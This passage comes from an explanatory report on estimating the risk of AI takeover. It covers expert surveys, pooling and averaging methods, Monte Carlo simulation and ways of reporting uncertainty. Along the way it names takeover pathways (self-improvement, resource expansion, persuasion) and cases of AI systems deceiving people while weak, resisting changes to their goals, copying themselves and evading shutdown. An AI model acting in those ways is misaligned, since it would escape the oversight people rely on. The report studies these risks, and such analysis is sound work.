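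Once an expert has given both the parts and the total, the forecaster can run three checks.

- **The total lies within its bounds.** These are the Fréchet bounds, worked out from the expert's own marginal probabilities.
- **Conditionals agree with marginals.** Suppose an expert gives resource expansion a 6% chance overall, partial success at persuasion a 30% chance, and resource expansion a 25% chance when persuasion has partly succeeded. The cases with partial persuasion alone come to 30% × 25% = 7.5%, which is already more than 6%.
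- **Both directions give the same joint probability.** If persuasion has a 4% chance, and self-improvement has a 50% chance given persuasion, both succeed in 2% of futures. If self-improvement has a 10% chance overall, the chance of persuasion given self-improvement must then be 20%.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, another FRI report, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues checked whether the conditional probabilities in 647 sets of forecasts were consistent with the unconditional ones, and asked participants to revise any that weren't. Six sets were still inconsistent afterwards. Another seven implied that a catastrophe was certain or impossible if some event didn't happen, which the researchers took to be mistakes. They dropped all 13 sets, or 2%. Passing this check doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, since even random numbers will sometimes pass.

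Comparing a direct estimate with a calculated one can expose much larger problems. One participant's answers to a series of questions taken from Carlsmith implied a probability about a hundredth of their direct estimate. They thought the two outcomes were worded slightly differently, but also admitted raising their direct estimate because the future was so uncertain. They then halved the direct estimate from 0.2% to 0.1%, which left most of the gap.

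### What discussion did to the estimates

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated several dangers to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median answers for AI by 2100 were:

| Outcome caused by AI | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
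| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 3% | 0.38% |

Neither group persuaded the other much, although FRI offered rewards for persuasive arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't spent long enough on the case for AI risk. In April and May 2023, FRI therefore ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

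The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side.

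By the end, both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, but their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were still far apart. The sceptics' median had moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public rather than the sceptics. Lack of time or understanding is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

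These are estimates of existential catastrophe, not of takeover. The definition required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% because they now gave more weight to takeovers that leave people alive, which they put at 10%, so their probability of takeover may not have fallen.

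The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Both thought that AI better than people at more than 95% of economically important mental work would probably exist by 2100 (the medians were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing extinction, halving the population or making most people miserable within 1,000 years, and the concerned gave it 40%. The main lesson in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) is that the sceptics are also concerned about the long term. The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. This question comes closest to asking about takeover, though some participants might have welcomed the change.

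The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. A forecaster should therefore expect to keep two very different estimates for some time, even with a few more years of evidence.

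### Finding the most informative questions

Experts have limited patience, so it helps to know which questions to ask. FRI ranks questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer would change someone's estimate, weighted by how likely each answer is. For example, suppose someone gives an existential catastrophe a 25% chance. They think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would remove, on average, about 5% of their uncertainty about the catastrophe. A dramatic event with almost no chance of happening would score much lower.

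McCaslin's team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, named plausible events that would change their estimate, and said by how much. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answer. Eight sceptical superforecasters then judged each question in about a minute. The researchers used these judgements and rankings by colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views to shortlist questions for closer study.

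Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites. McCaslin and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact rankings because the groups were so small. The question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life ranked first for 2030 with both superforecasters and concerned experts. The superforecasters said this development would multiply their estimate of the probability of extinction by 13 on average, but one of the eight had multiplied theirs by 100, from 0.1% to 10%, while the other seven averaged no change. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly think the group agreed on an important warning sign.

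### Whether anyone asked about links between pathways

The FRI studies asked mainly how an event would change the chance of extinction or existential catastrophe, not how one takeover pathway would change another. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic would raise their 0.1% estimate to 1% if AI systems proved able to copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown, and to 1.5% if an AI system had changed or heavily influenced the result of a democratic election of its own accord. These answers concern early success at resource expansion and persuasion, but nobody asked whether an AI system that had swung an election would find it easier to gather resources. The 2021 survey of takeover scenarios did not ask about links between scenarios either.

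The nearest attempt was a follow-up by McCaslin's team in early 2024. Seven superforecasters considered four events: AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, cheap pathogens that could cause extinction becoming feasible, AI systems killing over a million people with no effective response, and developers shutting down an expensive AI system because it had sought power. They gave a probability for each of the 16 combinations of these events happening or not happening, and these probabilities had to add up to 100%. They also gave a probability of extinction under each combination. A spreadsheet showed them the overall risk their answers implied.

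On average, the participants put the chance of extinction at 0.94%. This rose to 6.2% if both the pathogens and the mass deaths happened, and to about ten times the original figure if all four events did. They put the chance of both the pathogens and the deaths at 2.8%. In earlier surveys, their separate averages for these events were 39% and 6%, which would make the chance of both 2.3% if the events were independent. The participants may therefore have seen little connection between them, although the surveys were months apart and used different formats.

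The events were warning signs rather than pathways, but the same format would work for takeover. Self-improvement, resource expansion and persuasion can succeed or fail in only eight combinations. An expert who gives a probability for each combination has also determined every marginal and conditional probability and the total probability of takeover, so these can't contradict each other. Some combinations will be rare and hard to imagine, so the expert could answer the conditional questions first, then check the eight probabilities they imply and correct any that seem wrong.

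FRI has put some of its questions to a wider public. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a forecasting website, asks people to estimate the probability of extinction from AI twice for each of four indicators, once assuming the indicator occurs and once assuming it doesn't. These questions still concern extinction, and they predate the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents did several things that the sceptics had wanted to see demonstrated. Answers given before the incident are therefore a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

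### Bostrom and Goertzel in one model

Forecasters can sometimes turn an expert's published arguments into probabilities when the expert hasn't filled in a questionnaire. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) did this in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, using ASI-PATH, the fault tree whose upper layers form a chain of six conditions. On three of the six, they compared the views of Nick Bostrom with those of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's book.

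Bostrom argued that an AI might behave well while it was weak, then try to take over once it was strong enough. Goertzel thought that an AI with bad goals would reveal them long before it learned to deceive people, which would make it easier to contain in time. Bostrom also thought it would be very hard to give a machine human values, whereas Goertzel thought these values were harder to learn than most concepts but could be learned by ordinary methods. Bostrom expected an AI to resist changes to its goals, while Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, which could be compatible with human ones.

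| Condition for catastrophe | On Bostrom's view | On Goertzel's view | Weight given to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI fails to give itself safe goals | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| All three | 51% | 10% | |

The weights are the three researchers' judgements of whose argument was stronger, with Goertzel getting the remaining weight on each condition. Averaging the probabilities for each condition with these weights and multiplying the averages gives 51% × 55% × 90.5%, or about 25%. Equal weights give 26%.

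Baum and colleagues, rather than the two experts, chose these probabilities with little effort, mainly to illustrate the method. They also set the other three conditions to 100%. They thought it far from certain that anyone would build an AI able to start improving itself, so they expected 25% to be too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. The range from 10% to 51% leaves out the possibility that both experts are wrong.

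The exercise is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. The experts are 50 percentage points apart on whether people can give an AI safe goals, but only 10 points apart on containment. The exercise also showed a link between conditions that would be missed by asking about each one separately. Isolating an AI should make containment less likely to fail, but it could also give the AI fewer chances to learn human values. Bostrom had favoured strict isolation, and Goertzel had argued that an AI would be safer if it interacted with many people. Researchers should therefore ask experts about safe goals twice, once assuming the AI is strictly isolated and once assuming it isn't.

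### A trap in averaging

Suppose two experts each consider two takeover pathways independent. The first gives each pathway a 50% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75%. The second gives each a 1% chance, for a combined chance of 1.99%. The average of the two combined chances is 38.5%.

A forecaster who averages the marginals first gets 25.5% for each pathway. If the forecaster then assumes the pathways are independent, as both experts do, the total is 1 − (0.745 × 0.745) = 44.5%. This is six percentage points higher than the average of the experts' own totals, even though both methods use the same answers and give the experts equal weight.

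To see which is right, imagine 1,000 futures, with 500 drawn from each expert's model. The first expert's 500 contain 375 takeovers and the second's contain about ten, so the total is 385 out of 1,000, or 38.5%. The first pathway would succeed in 255 futures, and in about 125 of those the second would succeed too. So if one pathway would succeed, the other has a 49% chance of succeeding, compared with 25.5% overall. Uncertainty about which expert to believe makes the pathways dependent, as a common cause would, even though neither expert thinks they are. Success on one suggests that the pessimistic expert was right, which makes success on the other more likely.

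With a chain, the error is in the opposite direction. Bostrom's and Goertzel's totals average 31%, but averaging their figures for each condition and then multiplying gives 26%. The lower figure would be correct if being right about one condition were no evidence of being right about another. That is possible, since someone could reasonably agree with Goertzel about deception and with Bostrom about whether an AI guards its goals. But if one of them understands AI better, or if all of an expert's answers depend on one unstated assumption, the correct figure is nearer 31%.

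The forecaster should therefore pool whole models unless there is a good reason to mix their parts. To do this, the forecaster works out the probability each expert's model gives to each of the eight combinations of success and failure, averages each probability across experts, and uses the averages to calculate the total, the links and the effect of any defence. The experts could first try out one another's models. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes borrowing another person's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities, since it is easier to correct a flawed model than to invent one.

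Taking the median for each question separately may also produce a set of probabilities that no single expert holds, since each median may come from a different person. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probabilities of 11 mutually exclusive outcomes by 2100, including "other". The sceptics' medians add up to only 78% and the concerned group's to 91.5%, partly because some people left answers blank.

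### Averages and the geometric mean of odds

Taking an ordinary average of probabilities, with or without weights, is called linear pooling. The main alternative works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For two experts with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

pooled odds = √[p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂)]

With more experts, the forecaster multiplies all their odds together and takes the corresponding root. The two methods can differ greatly:

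| Estimates | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 1.99%, from the invented example | 38.5% | 19.8% |
| 51% and 10%, for Bostrom and Goertzel | 31% | 25% |
| 20% and 0.12%, the final medians in the adversarial collaboration | 10.1% | 1.7% |

In the last row, the average hardly depends on how sceptical the sceptics are. If they had said one in a million, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. The geometric mean is sensitive to the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, which is an advantage only if the sceptics can judge such small probabilities. One of them meant to enter one in a million and typed a much smaller number by mistake. In a group of 11, entering one such probability ten times too low lowers the pooled odds by about a fifth but barely changes the average. A single answer of 0% makes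 the geometric mean zero, whatever the others answer.

The geometric mean of odds can also give different totals depending on whether we pool the experts' answers before or after adding up the pathways. Suppose each takeover is counted under only one of two pathways. One expert gives the pathways 40% and 10%, and another gives them 1% and 4%. Pooling the odds for each pathway gives 7.6% and 6.4%, which add up to 14%. Pooling the odds of the experts' totals, 50% and 5%, gives 18.7%. Averaging the probabilities gives a total of 27.5% either way.

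For this reason, linear pooling is better for a model with several linked parts. It treats the experts' answers as competing accounts of the world, one of which may be right. The geometric mean is more suitable when the experts have different evidence about a single event and the forecaster wants a compromise between them. A forecaster can use linear pooling for the model and also report the geometric mean of the experts' totals, to show how much the estimate depends on the pooling method.

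Neither method corrects for who took part. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' average was 0.46% and the concerned group's was 23.8%, so the average for all 22 people was about 12%. If the organisers had recruited 20 sceptics and two concerned participants, with the same group averages, the overall average would have been 2.6%. They chose equal numbers to study a disagreement, not to represent expert opinion, so the 12% mainly reflects that choice.

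### Why a market on takeover would not work

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as £1, if an event happens, and the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. A conditional market cancels all trades and refunds the money if a stated condition isn't met. For example, a contract might pay £1 if a bank loses money to AI fraud, conditional on a new law passing. If it sells for 18p, traders think there is about an 18% chance of the loss if the law passes.

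The price of a contract that pays £1 if AI takes over wouldn't show how likely traders think takeover is. If every trader thinks it has a 10% chance, the contract should sell for about 10p. But buyers would collect their £1 only in a world where AI systems made the most important decisions, and by then the exchange might have closed, the money might be worthless and the buyers might be dead. Few people would pay much for that, so the price would be close to zero even if everybody was worried. Long deadlines also distort the price, because £1 due in 2100 is worth only about 11p today at an interest rate of 3%.

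Conditional prices also mix the effect of an event with what the event reveals about the world. For example, if governments would ban a kind of AI research only after a terrible accident, traders might expect more AI disasters with a ban than without one, even if the ban itself made people safer.

Markets could still help with the early stages of the pathways, when traders would be able to spend their winnings. One contract might pay if investigators find before 2030 that AI agents hold at least £10 million their owners can't recover, conditional on an earlier finding that AI agents had secretly influenced officials. A second could pay on the same finding, conditional on no such influence having come to light. The difference between the two prices would be evidence about the link from persuasion to resources.

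Some questions can't be settled in time to pay forecasters for being right. For these, *Improving judgments of existential risk* focuses on reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgements, so the organisers can pay the winners within weeks. This gives forecasters a reason to think carefully about what other careful people will conclude, but one who has noticed something the others have missed will earn more by leaving it out of their answer.

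## Reporting how uncertain the total is

A combined probability of 14.4% looks precise, but it is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. It came from the invented example with a 20% chance of a shared flaw in training, after which the three pathways succeed with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose the forecaster isn't sure of any of these numbers. A simple way to see how much this matters is to change one of them at a time and leave the others alone:

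| Estimate | Low and high values | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the shared flaw | 5% to 40% | 3.6% to 28.8% |
| Self-improvement succeeds, given the flaw | 30% to 70% | 12.2% to 16.6% |
| Resource expansion succeeds, given the flaw | 10% to 50% | 12.8% to 16.0% |
| Persuasion succeeds, given the flaw | 10% to 30% | 13.7% to 15.1% |

The flaw matters most because no pathway can succeed without it. If one pathway becomes less likely, the other two can still succeed.

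This method misses cases in which several estimates are wrong together. The total is 2.2% with all four estimates at their low values and 35.8% with all four at their high values. The forecaster needs to vary all the estimates at once to judge how likely such combinations are.

### Simulating thousands of totals

A Monte Carlo simulation calculates the total thousands of times, drawing each input at random from a set of plausible values, and shows how the results are spread. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by the health economist Alex Bates, writing as Froolow, used one to re-examine Carlsmith's chain of six conditions. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at about 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.

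The data came from a survey of 42 readers of online forums where people discuss existential risk. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates told respondents to assume that AGI would exist, which removed Carlsmith's first condition. Bates also added a step to exclude disasters that someone had deliberately ordered an AI system to cause.

| Step, if all earlier steps hold | Average, everyone | Average, experts |
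|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
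| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

When asked directly for the overall risk, the two groups in the survey gave average estimates of 23.2% and 39.1%. They differed most about whether people could stop a misbehaving system before it disempowered everyone.

Bates then ran the simulation in four steps:

1. Collect all the answers to each of the six questions.
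2. Pick one answer to each question at random, so that the six may come from six different people.
3. Multiply them to get the risk in one simulated world.
4. Repeat until there are 5,000 simulated worlds.

The risk was below 3% in just over half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates summarized the results with a single figure, 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of the odds across all 5,000 worlds, and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

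Low results are common because a single low answer can produce one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%. A high answer can't make up for the low one, since even a sixth answer of 100% would leave the product at 1.3%.

### The typical world and the average world

The simple average of the simulated risks was about 9.7%, six times the headline figure. Most worlds had a risk well below this average, but a few very dangerous ones raised it.

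Several commenters argued that the chance of catastrophe should be the average risk across worlds. If 5% of worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the average. The overall chance therefore can't be 1.6%, even if every other world is safe.

Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no signs of alien life. The paper estimated a quantity, the number of civilisations in the universe. Suppose our galaxy is equally likely to contain a million other civilisations or none. The average is half a million, which is misleading when the question is whether there are any at all, because there is a 50% chance that there are none.

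Uncertainty about a probability works differently. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Over 1,000 such cases, the event happens about 250 times, so 25% is the right figure for a bet. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. Someone using that figure would turn down a bet that pays £80 if the event happens and loses £20 if it doesn't. Accepting the bet in all 1,000 cases would earn about £5,000.

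The simulation also didn't lower the average. When inputs vary independently, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Bates later multiplied the simple averages for the six steps, with no random draws, and got 9.74%, which matches the simulation's average. The 18.7% in the table is higher because it uses the geometric mean of odds for each step, which gives extra weight to answers such as 99.9%. So the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from using different kinds of average at different stages.

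Bates replied that the choice of average was secondary and that any single figure hides the spread. One of the replies gives the example of a buyer who hears that houses in a neighbourhood have about a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder explains that the risk is 50% in houses wired by a bad electrician and 1% in the rest. Since a plan made for a 10% risk would suit neither kind of house, the buyer should find out who did the wiring, then either replace it or stop worrying.

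This is a good reason to publish the spread if it describes different kinds of world, but the survey can't establish that it does. The 5,000 simulated worlds mostly reflect how much the 42 respondents disagreed. One respondent may think that survival depends on unpredictable events and has an even chance. Another may think that making AI safe is either easy or hopeless, with an even chance of each, and that research could show which. Both would answer 50%, and the simulation treats their answers alike, but only the second has a reason to pay for the research.

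They also depend heavily on a few unusually optimistic answers. When Bates reran the analysis without the most extreme answers, including the lowest tenth for each step, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

### Inputs that rise and fall together

Bates described the method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Picking each answer separately assumes that a low answer on one step tells us nothing about the next, which can be a costly assumption. Suppose takeover needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening:

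| First step | Second step | Product | Share of worlds if the steps vary independently | Share if they vary together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 25% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 25% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 25% | 50% |
| | | **Average product** | **25%** | **41%** |

The average for each step is 50% either way, but the average product rises from 25% to 41% because a high chance on one step is always paired with a high chance on the other. If either step were enough for takeover, the total would instead fall from 75% to 59%, the same reversal as when averaging experts' answers.

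When Bates multiplied each survey respondent's own six answers, the results averaged 17.3%, compared with about 9.6% when the simulation mixed answers from different people. Missing answers may explain part of the gap, but people who were optimistic about one step also tended to be optimistic about others.

Bates thought a difference of this size didn't matter much when the estimates spanned more than a factor of ten. That is reasonable if only the rough scale matters. But the Future Fund's own figure was 15%, which looks too high against 9.6% and too low against 17.3%. Bates also tried a shorter chain, merging steps that seemed hard to separate, and the headline figure barely changed. This addresses overlap between those steps, but not a general optimism that affects every answer.

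One solution is to pick one respondent at random in each run and use all of that person's answers, as when pooling whole models. Another is to draw a value for the common cause first. In a simulation of the three takeover pathways, each run could draw how hard it is to make AI systems safe, then draw a chance of success for each pathway that fits that difficulty. The forecaster still has to judge how strongly the difficulty and these chances are connected, but at least other people can see that judgement and dispute it.

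### Belief and Plausibility

A simulation shows how uncertain the inputs are, but every run still produces a probability. Lohn proposes reporting two other figures, Belief and Plausibility, because most of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance rather than chance.

He illustrates them with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for a star covers one side in six, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, or 17%. The evidence against a star covers two sides in six, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting it, which is 4/6, or 67%. If you had to give a probability, you might answer 33%, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

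For AI, Lohn suggests a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C ÷ (C + N). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

The triplets can show why two people's probabilities differ. In the adversarial collaboration between people sceptical and concerned about AI risk, the early estimates were 0.1% and 25%. Lohn points out that both could come from the same Belief. A sceptic with the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, and a concerned person with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. They agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, but the sceptic thinks there is good evidence against it, while the concerned person thinks we know almost nothing. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so this is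 only a possible explanation.

Combining experts' estimates is harder. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which leaves a Belief of 32%. If each instead assigns the rest to no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence contradicts the other's.

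Yager's rule counts this conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what is left, so the Belief becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. The last row of the table assumes the analyst treats each expert's second triplet as 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance.

| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
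| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but experts only 30% reliable | about 8% | 58% to 59% |

The same two statements can therefore produce a Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst used. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes paradoxical results are an important shortcoming.

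Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Suppose ten people read the same article, and each then assigns a Belief of 15% to catastrophe and leaves the other 85% undecided. Either rule would combine these into a Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%, even though all ten relied on one article. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of compromise that would leave the Belief at 15%. AI researchers mostly read one another's work and see the same tests, so pooling will usually be the better way to combine their estimates.

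A Bayesian, who represents every kind of uncertainty with probabilities, would reply that you still have to weight the possibilities to make a decision. Suppose someone offers you a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if the die shows a star. The ticket is worth 17p by your Belief and 67p by its Plausibility, so to decide, you have to judge how likely the hidden sides are to have stars. If you think they resemble the sides you have seen, the chance of a star is 33% and you should refuse. If you think each hidden side has an even chance of having a star, it is 42% and you should buy. A government deciding whether to pause a training run has to make the same kind of judgement about the possibilities its evidence doesn't settle.

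Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability as well as the strength of the evidence. Even people who reject his rules can use the answers about evidence to see which estimates more research is likely to change.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the more basic objection that putting numbers on AI risk makes speculation look like measurement. They argue that forecasts of rare or unique events shouldn't guide policy unless the events arise in a purely physical system. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from known laws, for example, but nobody has such laws for companies, governments and future AI systems. They accept that clear evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late, but point out that governments also have to set priorities and don't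 spend much effort on risks such as alien invasion.

The record of AI forecasting gives them some support. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research organisation, reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, although an earlier analysis of different questions found that they did better. It also cites a large survey of AI experts whose answers changed with the wording of the questions. These forecasts concerned ordinary technical progress, which is easier to forecast than takeover.

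One reply is that if we can't say whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, we can't say whether restrictions on AI are necessary. A government that leaves AI alone because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were low. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help across a range of risk estimates partly answers this. Better protection against cyberattacks, for example, is useful whether or not AI ever threatens to take over. But some decisions, such as whether to allow a particular system, depend on how high the risk is.

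Supporters of forecasting also argue that giving numbers makes people accountable. Someone who gives events a 25% chance of happening by 2030 can build up a track record, which is impossible for someone who only says that takeover "could well happen", since no outcome would prove them wrong. This argument is stronger for early warning signs than for takeover itself, because even a perfect record on questions about the next five years may be little evidence of how well a person judges something that has never happened.

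How reliable a forecast needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose the chance of takeover lies somewhere between 2% and 36%, as in the example with four uncertain estimates. If a safety measure is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 1%, the government should adopt it, and a more precise estimate would make no difference. If the measure is worth adopting only above 15%, the range doesn't show whether to adopt it, and anyone who claims that the 14.4% figure does is making the mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It is therefore useful to work out the threshold before refining the estimate.

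### When the model is wrong

A range that comes from varying a model's inputs assumes that the model itself is right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) why this is dangerous when the calculated risk is very small. The full chance of disaster is:

(chance the model is sound × risk according to the model) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

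Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1%. The possible flaw then adds one in 10,000 to the total, a hundred times the model's own estimate. Making the model's calculation more precise would hardly change the total. Similarly, some of Bates's simulated worlds had risks of around one in a million, which are hard to take seriously because the chance that Carlsmith's chain leaves something out is far greater than one in a million.

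*What are the odds?* (2025) gives an example of a flaw that could matter for AI, where a model may assume four layers of protection when there are only two. If the layers are independent and each fails 10% of the time, the risk is 1% instead of 0.01%. Even a 10% chance that two of the layers are missing raises the overall risk to about 0.11%.

With larger estimates, a flawed model may give a total that is too high or too low. Suppose the forecaster thinks the model behind the 14.4% has a 30% chance of being badly wrong. If the risk in that case is 2%, the total falls to about 11%, and if it is 50%, the total rises to about 25%. A forecaster can't calculate the chance of an unknown mistake, but can build a second model with a different structure and see how far the answers differ.

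Bates found only one published model that met the essay's requirements, so the simulation can't be used to estimate much of the structural error. One of the model's assumptions is that only one AGI ever exists, or at least that only the most dangerous one matters. This makes the figure too low if people have to contain each new system separately.

### When scenarios are more useful than a number

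Scenario planning tests a plan against several possible futures without first deciding which is most likely. Convergence Analysis recommends it alongside forecasting. The planner chooses a few features of the world that would affect the plan, such as how soon AGI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Three possible values for each of those two features give nine scenarios, and the planner checks how the plan would do in each.

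For example, a law that lets regulators freeze assets held by AI systems might work well if AI improves slowly and accumulates wealth over decades, but it would do much less if a system could take over within months of improving its own software. A planner can learn this without knowing the probability of either future, and can then look for a second measure that would help against a fast takeover.

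Combining features matters because one can change the effect of another. For example, people might prefer AGI to arrive later if it is hard to make safe, but sooner if it is easy. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law in which five features produced 486 scenarios. That was too many to work through, so the researchers considered most of the features one at a time. Another study had 14 features and more than 15 million combinations. It used experts' forecasts to reduce these to four typical scenarios, which are therefore only as trustworthy as the forecasts.

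Scenario planning also doesn't show how to divide a budget when different plans work in different scenarios. Somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely, so planners can use the method to identify questions worth forecasting, but they still need the forecasts.

A stress test across dependence assumptions is more limited, because the forecaster keeps the probability of each pathway fixed and changes only the assumed links between pathways. The Fréchet bounds limit how far the total can move, so the test matters more for choosing a defence than for estimating the total. In the earlier example, replacing the essential flaw with a milder one changed the total by only about three points but reversed the advice on which defence to fund first. A funder who received only the total would not know that the advice had changed.

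Scenarios are better when people have to prepare for an emergency, or when they can describe the possible futures but can't defend any probabilities for them. A stress test is better when the probabilities are reliable enough to use but the links are in doubt. People still need a numerical estimate when a decision has a definite threshold, such as whether to permit a system whose benefits justify a 1% risk but not a 5% risk.

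### A template for the estimate

An estimate is of little use to other people unless they know what it covers and assumes, whichever method produced it. The template below has six entries, and the right-hand column shows them filled in for the invented example.

| Entry | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The definition, including whether the outcome has to be irreversible | AI systems with goals people would reject make the most consequential decisions, and people can't reverse this |
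| Date | The deadline, and what has to happen by then | People lose any realistic chance of regaining control by the end of 2036 |
| Pathways | Those included, and any allowance for others | Self-improvement, resource expansion and persuasion, with no allowance for others |
| Links assumed | Common causes, enabling links and pre-emption | All three need the same flaw in training and are independent if it exists; none helps another |
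| Range | A central figure, low and high figures, and how the forecaster got them | About 14%; 4% to 29% if only the chance of the flaw varies; 2% to 36% if all four estimates are low or high together |
| Assumption that moves the range most | The estimate or link, and its effect | The chance of the flaw: halving it halves the total |

Forecasters should explain what their range means, since it could be the middle 90% of simulated results, the span from the lowest to the highest expert estimate, or the spread of totals from several models. A forecaster who ran a simulation should also say whether the central figure is the average or the typical result, and whether the inputs varied together. Rounding the total helps too, because "14.4%" suggests more precision than any of these methods can provide.

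A reader who disagrees with part of the estimate can then correct that part, for example by adding an allowance for pathways the forecaster left out.

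## Testing and revising the estimate

A forecaster can test an estimate of AI takeover only by checking what the same model predicts about earlier events. If a takeover happens, people will have lost the power to act on the result, and if the deadline passes without one, that outcome is consistent with a forecast of either 1% or 40%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends tracking accuracy on such intermediate questions.

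### Predictions that come due sooner

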